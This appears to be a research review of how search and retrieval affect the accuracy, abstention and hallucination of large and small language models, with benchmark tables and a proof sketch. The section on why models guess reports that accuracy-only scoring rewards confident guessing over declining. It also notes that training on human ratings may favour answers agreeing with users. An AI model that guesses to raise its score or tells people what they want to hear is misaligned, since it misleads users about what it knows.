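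Vuong and colleagues compared their harness with two others, using GPT-5.4, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 and the 30-billion-parameter Tongyi DeepResearch. It gave the highest accuracy with every model on all three question sets, without extra training.

Better tools can make up for a lack of specialized training. In *When Connectivity Misleads* (2026), the general-purpose Qwen3.8 with tools for exploring a document collection generally did better than agents with 30 to 35 billion parameters trained specifically for this kind of research, though the test used only 100 BrowseComp-Plus questions. But the benefit varies by model. The search loop in *MuninAI* (2026) improved the scores of two Qwen models about three times as much as that of gpt-oss-20B.

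### Teaching a small model to search

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Search, Do not Guess* that small models searched less than large ones, despite knowing less. On HotpotQA, Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters searched 1.72 times per question, and the 32-billion-parameter version searched 3.02 times.

One example question asks for the birth country of the director of the film *The Great Silence*. The large model searched for the director, found Sergio Corbucci, searched for his birthplace and answered Italy. The small model wrote that it needed to search but never issued a search command. It first named Sergio Leone as the director, then suggested Corbucci and described the name as Spanish-sounding.

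A common remedy is distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher". Liu and colleagues had the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 work through 18,000 HotpotQA questions and recorded its trajectories (its reasoning, searches and results). They kept the trajectories that ended in a good answer and trained the small model to reproduce them.

Training the student to imitate the teacher helped less than the researchers had hoped, because the teacher often skips a search when it already knows a fact. A student that copies this habit skips searches for facts it doesn't know. The researchers examined 66 questions that the teacher got right and the student got wrong. In 33, the student had relied on incorrect recall or distrusted what it retrieved, and in 23 it had searched too little or badly, with some overlap. Only 13 involved faulty reasoning.

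They therefore instructed the teacher to look up every fact, even when it could answer without searching, and discarded trajectories containing phrases such as "I remember". They call this rule the Always-Search Policy. The table gives word-overlap scores. Bamboogle contains 125 multi-step questions.

| Model | HotpotQA | Bamboogle | BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, no extra training | 42.3 | 50.6 | 3.2 |
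| Qwen3 1.7B, ordinary distillation | 47.9 | 53.2 | 10.1 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, always-search distillation | 57.6 | 70.6 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3 8B, no extra training | 58.2 | 71.5 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3 32B (the teacher) | 60.3 | 73.1 | 21.0 |

On HotpotQA and Bamboogle, the trained model came within 3 points of a teacher almost 19 times its size. When the researchers made 10% of the searches fail, the trained model's score dropped by 2.3 points, compared with 12.1 for a model trained by ordinary distillation.

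Searching every time differs from the adaptive retrieval that worked for GPT-3. To test whether the small model could also skip some searches, Liu and colleagues trained a separate network to estimate the model's confidence, then let the model answer from memory the 5% of search queries it was most confident about. This lowered the small model's score on HotpotQA by 4.8 points and the 32-billion-parameter model's by only 0.3.

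There are two reasons not to conclude that 1.7 billion parameters are enough. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 summarised the retrieved documents for every model in the experiment, so the small model never had to read them itself. The new rule also brought no improvement on BrowseComp-Plus, where the small model scored less than half as high as its teacher. In *CAFE* (2026), two stages of training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's exact-match score on the same test only from 4.4% to 7.7%.

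### Reinforcement learning and the best small agents

A model trained by imitation learns only from what its teacher did, while reinforcement learning lets it learn from its own searches. *LiteResearcher* (Qu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used both methods on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, first a short round of imitation to teach it how to use the search tools, then reinforcement learning.

The agent made 73 million search and page requests during training, which would have been slow and expensive on the live web, so the team built a local copy of about 32 million web pages. A language model wrote questions from Wikipedia and news articles, and the team deleted each source article from the collection so that the agent had to find the answer elsewhere.

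The model tries each question eight times. If attempt *i* earns reward *r*<sub>*i*</sub>, its "advantage" is

*A*<sub>*i*</sub> = (*r*<sub>*i*</sub> − mean of the eight rewards) / (standard deviation of the eight rewards)

Training makes the steps in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and two of the eight attempts are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.75/0.43 ≈ 1.7 and each wrong one −0.25/0.43 ≈ −0.6. If all eight attempts are correct or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that question. The team therefore removed questions that the current model always or never got right before each training stage.

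The table compares the result with other open agents and with three large models. The research questions in GAIA and Xbench-DeepSearch are generally easier than those in BrowseComp.

| Agent | Parameters | GAIA (text only) | Xbench-DeepSearch | BrowseComp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteResearcher | 4 billion | 71.3% | 78.0% | 27.5% |
| AgentCPM-Explore | 4 billion | 63.9% | 70.0% | 24.1% |
| MiroThinker | 8 billion | 66.4% | 60.6% | 31.1% |
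| Tongyi DeepResearch | 30 billion | 70.9% | 75.0% | 43.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not published | 71.2% | 66.0% | 19.6% |
| GPT-5, high effort | not published | 76.4% | 77.8% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | large | 63.5% | 71.0% | 67.6% |

On GAIA and Xbench-DeepSearch, the 4-billion-parameter agent matched or beat systems many times its size. On BrowseComp, its score was half of GPT-5's and well under half of DeepSeek V3.2's. BrowseComp scores generally rose with size among the four open agents, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest score overall.

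The developers reported these results themselves. LiteResearcher's BrowseComp score comes from a sample of 400 questions, and for that test a separate model summarised the agent's earlier steps whenever the agent's input filled up. The large models in the table are from 2025, and newer ones such as GPT-5.6 may have widened the gap.

### Planning the searches and carrying them out

A system can also use a large model for only part of the work. *Think Big, Search Small* (Cai, Zhao and Li, 2026) splits the job between a planner and a searcher. The planner breaks the question into simpler ones, and the searcher looks up each of these and reports back. A third model, always the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, writes the final answer from the reports.

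The researchers varied the planner and the searcher separately, on 3,869 questions from five sets including HotpotQA and PopQA. The table below shows exact-match scores. In the middle column, the searcher is always the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3. In the last column, the planner is always DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has roughly 280 billion parameters.

| Model being varied | As planner | As searcher |
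|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 27.9 | 39.2 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 28.0 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 29.6 | 41.0 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 32.3 | 40.7 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 33.9 | 40.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.2 | 41.8 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion, trained as searcher | – | 41.8 |

Replacing the smallest planner with the largest added over 11 points. Replacing the smallest searcher with the largest added only 2.6 points, and training the small searcher closed that gap.

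A question about the paternal grandmother of Hugh Montgomerie, 7th Earl of Eglinton, shows why planning matters more. As the planner, DeepSeek first asked who Hugh's father was, and the small searcher found Alexander Montgomerie. DeepSeek then asked who Alexander's mother was, and the searcher correctly found Margaret Montgomerie.

With the 1.7-billion-parameter model as planner, the system first asked for Hugh's mother, and the searcher correctly reported Anne Livingstone. The planner then asked for Anne's parents, and the system ended up with Helenor Hay, apparently his grandmother on the wrong side of the family. Every lookup returned a true fact, so neither a better retriever nor a better reader would have helped.

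One weakness of the small searcher was that it almost never searched a second time. It did so on only 11 of 6,348 lookups, compared with 40% for the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Cai and colleagues trained it on successful single searches and on cases where the larger model had needed a second search to find the answer. After training, it matched DeepSeek-V4-Flash while processing 37% fewer tokens.

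The searcher's size may matter more when the planner is weaker. Enlarging the searcher from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters raised the score by 4.3 points with a 14-billion-parameter planner, compared with 1.5 points with DeepSeek as the planner. The experiment used a Wikipedia collection and allowed at most four rounds of planning, so it doesn't show that a 1.7-billion-parameter searcher could handle BrowseComp.

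Some of DeepSeek's advantage as a planner may come from stored facts as well as better reasoning. The researchers did not use it to write the final answers because its training data might have included the test questions. The same concern applies to planning, since a model that has memorized who Hugh Montgomerie's father was can more easily select the right thing to look up.

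## Wrong answers, abstentions and bad sources

Most of the scores so far measure accuracy alone, which hides the difference between a wrong answer and an abstention. Here are two invented systems that each face 100 questions:

| System | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% | 20 |
| Declines when unsure | 60 | 10 | 30 | 60% | 50 |

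The two systems have the same accuracy, but the cautious one scores much higher when a point is deducted for each wrong answer. If it guessed on the 30 questions it declined and got three right, its accuracy would rise to 63%, but its penalised score would fall from 50 to 26.

Whether a guess pays depends on the size of the penalty. If a wrong answer costs *w* points and a guess has probability *p* of being right, the guess earns on average

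*p* − *w*(1 − *p*)

which is positive only when *p* > *w*/(1 + *w*). With no penalty, every guess is worth making. With a penalty of one point, the system should answer only if it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of three points, more than 75%.

### Does size or search prevent more errors?

*The FACTS Leaderboard* has separate tests for models with and without search. The closed-book test has 2,104 questions. The search test has 1,884, many of which need two or more facts, and all the models use the same search engine. The Google team published the shares of right and declined answers. The table counts the rest as wrong, including a few that the grading model couldn't classify.

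| Model | Closed-book: right | Wrong | Declined | Search: right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 22.2 | 1.4 | 83.8 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2 | 34.9 | 1.9 | 63.9 | 23.5 | 12.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.6 | 64.3 | 5.1 | 60.0 | 18.5 | 21.5 |
| GPT-5 | 55.7 | 31.0 | 13.3 | 77.7 | 13.2 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0 | 16.4 | 67.6 | 67.9 | 9.6 | 22.5 |
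| o3 | 57.0 | 41.1 | 1.9 | 74.8 | 17.9 | 7.3 |
| o4-mini | 20.4 | 69.1 | 10.5 | 66.2 | 26.6 | 7.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.5 | 55.5 | 14.0 | 73.2 | 9.9 | 16.9 |

Without search, GPT-5 mini's share of correct answers was 40 percentage points lower than GPT-5's. With search, the gap was 10 points. The gaps between o3 and o4-mini and between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash also shrank with search. GPT-5 mini with search answered 9.6% of questions wrong, less than a third of GPT-5's error rate without search. This was also slightly lower than GPT-5's error rate with search, because GPT-5 mini declined to answer more questions.

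The two halves of the table use different questions, so they are only roughly comparable. To make both sets hard for closed-book models, the team kept only closed-book questions that five open models had all missed, and removed from the search test any question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. Flash then answered 60.0% of the remaining search questions when it could search, which is good evidence that search supplied the answers.

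A model can have higher accuracy than another and still give far more wrong answers. Without search, o4-mini answered 20.4% of the questions correctly and GPT-5 mini 16.0%, but o4-mini answered 69.1% wrongly and GPT-5 mini only 16.4%. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, o4-mini would score −48.7 and GPT-5 mini −0.4.

OpenAI has tested the same models on the same questions with web browsing on and off. It published the results in 2025 in GPT-5's system card, the report on a model's testing that a developer releases with the model. Two charts, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, give the percentage of false claims in long answers. The table uses FActScore's biographies and LongFact-Objects, which has questions about people, places and similar subjects.

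| Model | FActScore, no browsing | FActScore, browsing | LongFact-Objects, no browsing | LongFact-Objects, browsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 3.7 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 3.7 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 7.8 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| o3 | 24.2 | 5.7 | 7.9 | 5.1 |
| o4-mini | 37.7 | 5.1 | 9.6 | 4.1 |

On biographies, browsing cut every GPT-5 model's errors by about three-quarters. Without browsing, the full model made about half as many errors as the nano model, so nano with browsing made fewer errors than the full model without it. On LongFact-Objects, nano with browsing had the higher error rate, at 1.9% compared with 1.4% for the full model without browsing. OpenAI doesn't publish the models' sizes, so their names are only a rough guide to how much they differ in size.

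Better training mattered as much as size or search. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* lists gpt-5-thinking as the successor to o3. Without browsing, gpt-5-thinking made 85% fewer errors on biographies than o3, while browsing cut o3's errors by 76%.

A model can also lower its error rate by making fewer claims or sticking to safe ones. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* guards against this by also counting correct claims. On real ChatGPT conversations, 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were incorrect, against 12.7% of o3's. The newer model wasn't simply saying much less, since it made 7.2 correct claims per response and o3 made 7.7. Its error rate was still several times its rate on the two test sets, and 4.8% of its responses had at least one major error. OpenAI made all of these measurements itself.

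### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a model with about 600 billion parameters for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. The researchers trace such hallucinations (plausible but false statements) to two stages of training.

In the first stage, a model learns to imitate the statistics of a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues show that this produces errors even if every training document is true. Their argument compares writing with an easier task, judging whether a given text is valid. Let *V* be the set of valid texts and *E* the set of plausible but false ones. Half of the judging examples come from the true training text and half are errors picked at random from *E*. To turn a language model into a judge, one accepts a text if the model gives it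 a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of errors. If err<sub>judge</sub> is the judge's error rate and err is the probability that the model writes something false, then

err ≥ 2 · err<sub>judge</sub> − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

The proof takes only a few steps. Call the accepted texts *A*, and write *p* for the true distribution of text and *p̂* for the model's. The judge can reject a valid text or accept a false one, so

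2 · err<sub>judge</sub> = [1 − *p*(*A*)] + |*E* ∩ *A*|/|*E*|

Every accepted error has a probability above 1/|*E*| under the model, so the last term is at most *p̂*(*E* ∩ *A*), the model's probability of writing an accepted error. If δ is the difference between *p̂*(*A*) and *p*(*A*), the bracket is at most 1 − *p̂*(*A*) + δ. The term 1 − *p̂*(*A*) is the model's probability of writing a rejected text. Part of this probability falls on false texts, and the part that falls on valid texts is at most |*V*|/|*E*|, because each of those has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|. Adding these terms gives the bound 2 · err<sub>judge</sub> ≤ err + |*V*|/|*E*| + δ.

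For birthdays, each person has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so |*V*|/|*E*| is about 0.5%. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small after ordinary pretraining. If it is, and the judge gets 10% of its examples wrong, the model must write false statements at least about 19.5% of the time.

The judge does badly when facts follow no pattern and the training text rarely mentions them. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the bound implies that the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Retrieval helps most with these long-tail facts.

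False answers are avoidable despite the bound. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, though it would imitate the training text poorly. After pretraining, developers could teach a model to decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues think this has had limited success because most tests score only accuracy, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that declines when unsure. They would rather change how the main tests are scored than add more hallucination tests.

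The published scores fit this account. In the closed-book FACTS test, o3 was slightly more accurate than GPT-5, but its rate of wrong answers was ten percentage points higher. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that the August 2025 version of GPT-5 got 46% of SimpleQA right and 49% wrong, so it declined only about 5% of the questions. These results don't show that scoring caused the guessing, and there are other explanations. According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), Xu and colleagues proved in 2024 that no language model can be right on every possible input, and other researchers blame training on human ratings, because raters prefer answers that agree with them. The paper also cites evidence that models carry usable signals of their own uncertainty, which suggests that many wrong answers are avoidable.

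Kalai and colleagues say that their analysis also covers models that search. A model doesn't need to guess when its search finds the answer, but the same scoring still rewards a guess when the search fails.

### When the passages don't hold the answer

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested what models do after an inadequate search. They call a set of passages sufficient if it contains enough information to give a definite, plausible answer to the question. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient to answer "Which country does Ali live in?" because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding a passage that says Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille would make the set sufficient.

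Models declined to answer less often once they had passages to read. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstentions fell from 84.1% of questions to 52%, Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o's only from 34.4% to 31.2%. These figures appear to come from FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers change over time. The passages were sufficient to answer 77.4% of its questions, so the models were often right to start answering, and the drop alone doesn't show overconfidence.

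Results for 115 difficult questions are more informative, because people had labelled the passages by hand. The table gives percentages.

| Model | Sufficient: right | Declined | Wrong | Insufficient: right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 | 1.6 | 14.3 | 9.6 | 50.0 | 40.4 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 4.8 | 12.7 | 23.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 | 11.1 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 53.8 | 36.5 |
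| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8 | 4.8 | 17.5 | 7.7 | 73.1 | 19.2 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 71.4 | 3.2 | 25.4 | 9.6 | 55.8 | 34.6 |

With insufficient passages, every model gave a wrong answer at least 15% of the time, and two of the largest did so more than a third of the time. Gemini 1.5 Flash was wrong about half as often as the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. Only 52 questions had insufficient passages, so each one changes a model's error rate by about two percentage points, and the exact ranking is uncertain. With sufficient passages, the smallest model made the most errors.

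Retrieval can give a small model many more right answers mostly by reducing its abstentions, with only a small drop in wrong answers. On MuSiQue, whose questions combine two to four facts, retrieval raised a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's right answers from 6.6% to 28.8%. Its abstentions fell by 18 points, but its wrong answers fell only from 63.6% to 59.4%.

Earlier work suggests that retrieval can also make models more cautious. In *Investigating the Factual Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models with Retrieval Augmentation*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked models before each question whether they could answer it. On Natural Questions, Llama 2 gave up on 6.6% of questions without retrieval and 24.8% with passages from a vector-based retriever. But ChatGPT gave up less often with the passages (26.6%, down from 57.4%), although its exact-match score rose by only 6 points.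 It also judged its own answers more accurately (53.6% of the time, up from 43.4%), presumably because it could check them against the passages.

Training a small model to decline questions can have the opposite effect. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral on 2,000 questions, replacing the answer with "I don't know" for 400 whose passages were insufficient. On MuSiQue, the tuned model declined only 2.2% of questions, down from 11.8% before tuning, and its share of wrong answers rose to 74.8%.

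A separate program that withholds answers scoring below a chosen threshold worked better. The score combines the model's own estimate that the answer is right with another model's judgement of whether the passages are sufficient. This raised the share of correct answers among those released by 2% to 10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma. Declining whenever the passages were insufficient would have withheld many right answers, since the best models got 35% to 62% of such questions right on the larger question sets. Some of the questions they got right were yes-or-no questions, and for others the model supplied the missing fact from memory.

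### Finding the right report

Commercial chatbots have better search than the systems in most of these experiments. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six of them on 2,100 multiple-choice questions over two weeks in February 2026. Each day, Gemini 3 Flash wrote questions from new BBC reports in six languages, and all six chatbots answered with web search on. The researchers also wrote 100 English questions, each containing a false detail, for four of the chatbots. The table gives the results of both tests and the share of ordinary responses that cited at least one web address.

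| Chatbot | Accuracy | Responses with a citation | False detail noticed | Right despite false detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 98.3% | – | – |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 88.1% | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 84.7% | 80% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.4% | 96.2% | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 97.8% | 36% | 19% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 86.2% | – | – |

The accuracy figures are high partly because the chatbots chose from five options. When they had to write their own answers to one day's questions, average accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 71%. With search switched off, the five stronger chatbots got 51% to 61% of the American and Canadian questions right. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, scored higher than that with search, though its score covers all regions.

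Suzgun and colleagues used three language models to classify all 1,497 errors. In 38.8%, the chatbot had found nothing useful, and in 32.7% it had found a page on the right subject with different details. Only 3.3% of errors came from misreading the right source, which is about four in every thousand answers. The exact shares are uncertain because all three models agreed on just over half of the errors. Retrieval failures can come from the chatbot as well as the search engine, because the chatbot writes the query and chooses which results to use.

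One Hindi report gave Indians' share of the world's merchant sailors as 7%. Chatbots answered from English-language pages that put it at 10% to 12%, and were marked wrong even though their answers matched those pages. Accuracy on Hindi questions was 79%, about ten points lower than in any other language, and the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. Some of the gap may come from the test itself, since all the queries came from servers in the United States.

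Outdated pages cause similar mistakes. Suzgun and colleagues attribute 1.8% of the errors to confusion about dates, but they think the real share is higher because a page from the wrong date was often counted as a page with different details.

Reading errors were rarer among the chatbots than among the models tested by Joren and colleagues, which answered 3% to 25% of questions wrongly even when given passages that contained enough information to answer. This may be because the chatbots were newer and most of the news questions asked for a single detail. Joren and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions, some of which required several facts.

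The questions with false details test whether a chatbot will decline to answer or correct the user. One asked what percentage of Project 2025's policies the White House had started or completed, "according to the Heritage Foundation". The real report gave 53% but attributed the figure to another organisation, so the right response was to say there was not enough information. GPT-5 accepted the false detail in 64% of cases. Claude usually detected the false detail but often failed to recover the right answer. Grok detected it less often but scored highest, because its search tended to find the facts. The researchers wrote these questions to mislead, so ordinary users would see fewer such failures.

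### Tracing and correcting errors

Supporters of retrieval can reply that these errors can at least be fixed. A user can open the cited page, and someone can correct it if it is wrong, but an error in a model's weights is hard to find or remove.

Facts stored in a model's weights are generally hard to trace or correct. Kandpal and colleagues had to retrain a model without a set of documents to measure how those documents had affected its answers. Further training may also disturb other facts. After an update to GPT-5 in October 2025, OpenAI measured a rise in wrong answers on SimpleQA from 49% to 52%, though the addendum reporting this was about sensitive conversations, not factual recall. A model without retrieval also can't reliably name its sources. A researcher quoted in Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 Hallucinates Less than Previous Models Do* found that GPT-5 without internet access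 got 39% of its academic citations wrong.

Retrieval also leaves a record that helps developers diagnose errors. Suzgun and colleagues could separate failed searches from misread pages only because the chatbots used outside sources. No one can sort a closed-book model's errors this way from its answers alone.

Checking citations is less useful than the reply suggests. Three of the six chatbots gave no source for 12% to 15% of their responses. Citing sources more often didn't mean higher accuracy. GPT-5 cited sources in nearly every response and came fifth in accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro cited them least and came third. The Gemini models often gave redirect links, which users can open but programs can't trace to the original page, so large-scale checks are difficult. A cited page may also exist but not support the claim. Suzgun and colleagues cite research on medical answers in which 30% to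 50% of statements may have lacked adequate support. Checking the citation wouldn't have exposed the error about Indian sailors, because the cited page gave the same figure as the answer.

Correcting a source works best when the developer controls the datastore. Replacing Atlas's copy of Wikipedia changed most of the model's answers without retraining, though some old answers persisted. A chatbot that searches the web depends on pages its developer doesn't own. The developer can block a bad page, but other sites may repeat the mistake, and a correction to the original may not reach the chatbot. The BBC restricts automated access to its site, and Claude, GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini cited it in 0.2% of responses or fewer. Any information they gave from BBC reports presumably came through other sites, which might not copy a later correction.

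Retrieved passages can be sufficient in Joren and colleagues' sense and still be false, and a model that reads them perfectly will give a false answer with a citation that supports it. A large model may have the true fact in its weights, and Fouilhé and colleagues found that larger models more often kept to a memorised answer when the text contradicted it. This causes errors when the text is right. Overriding retrieved text accounted for 8.2% of the chatbots' errors and 21.2% of Gemini 3 Pro's. A small model has fewer stored facts to check a page against, so its reliability depends more on whether the people who maintain the datastore notice false pages.
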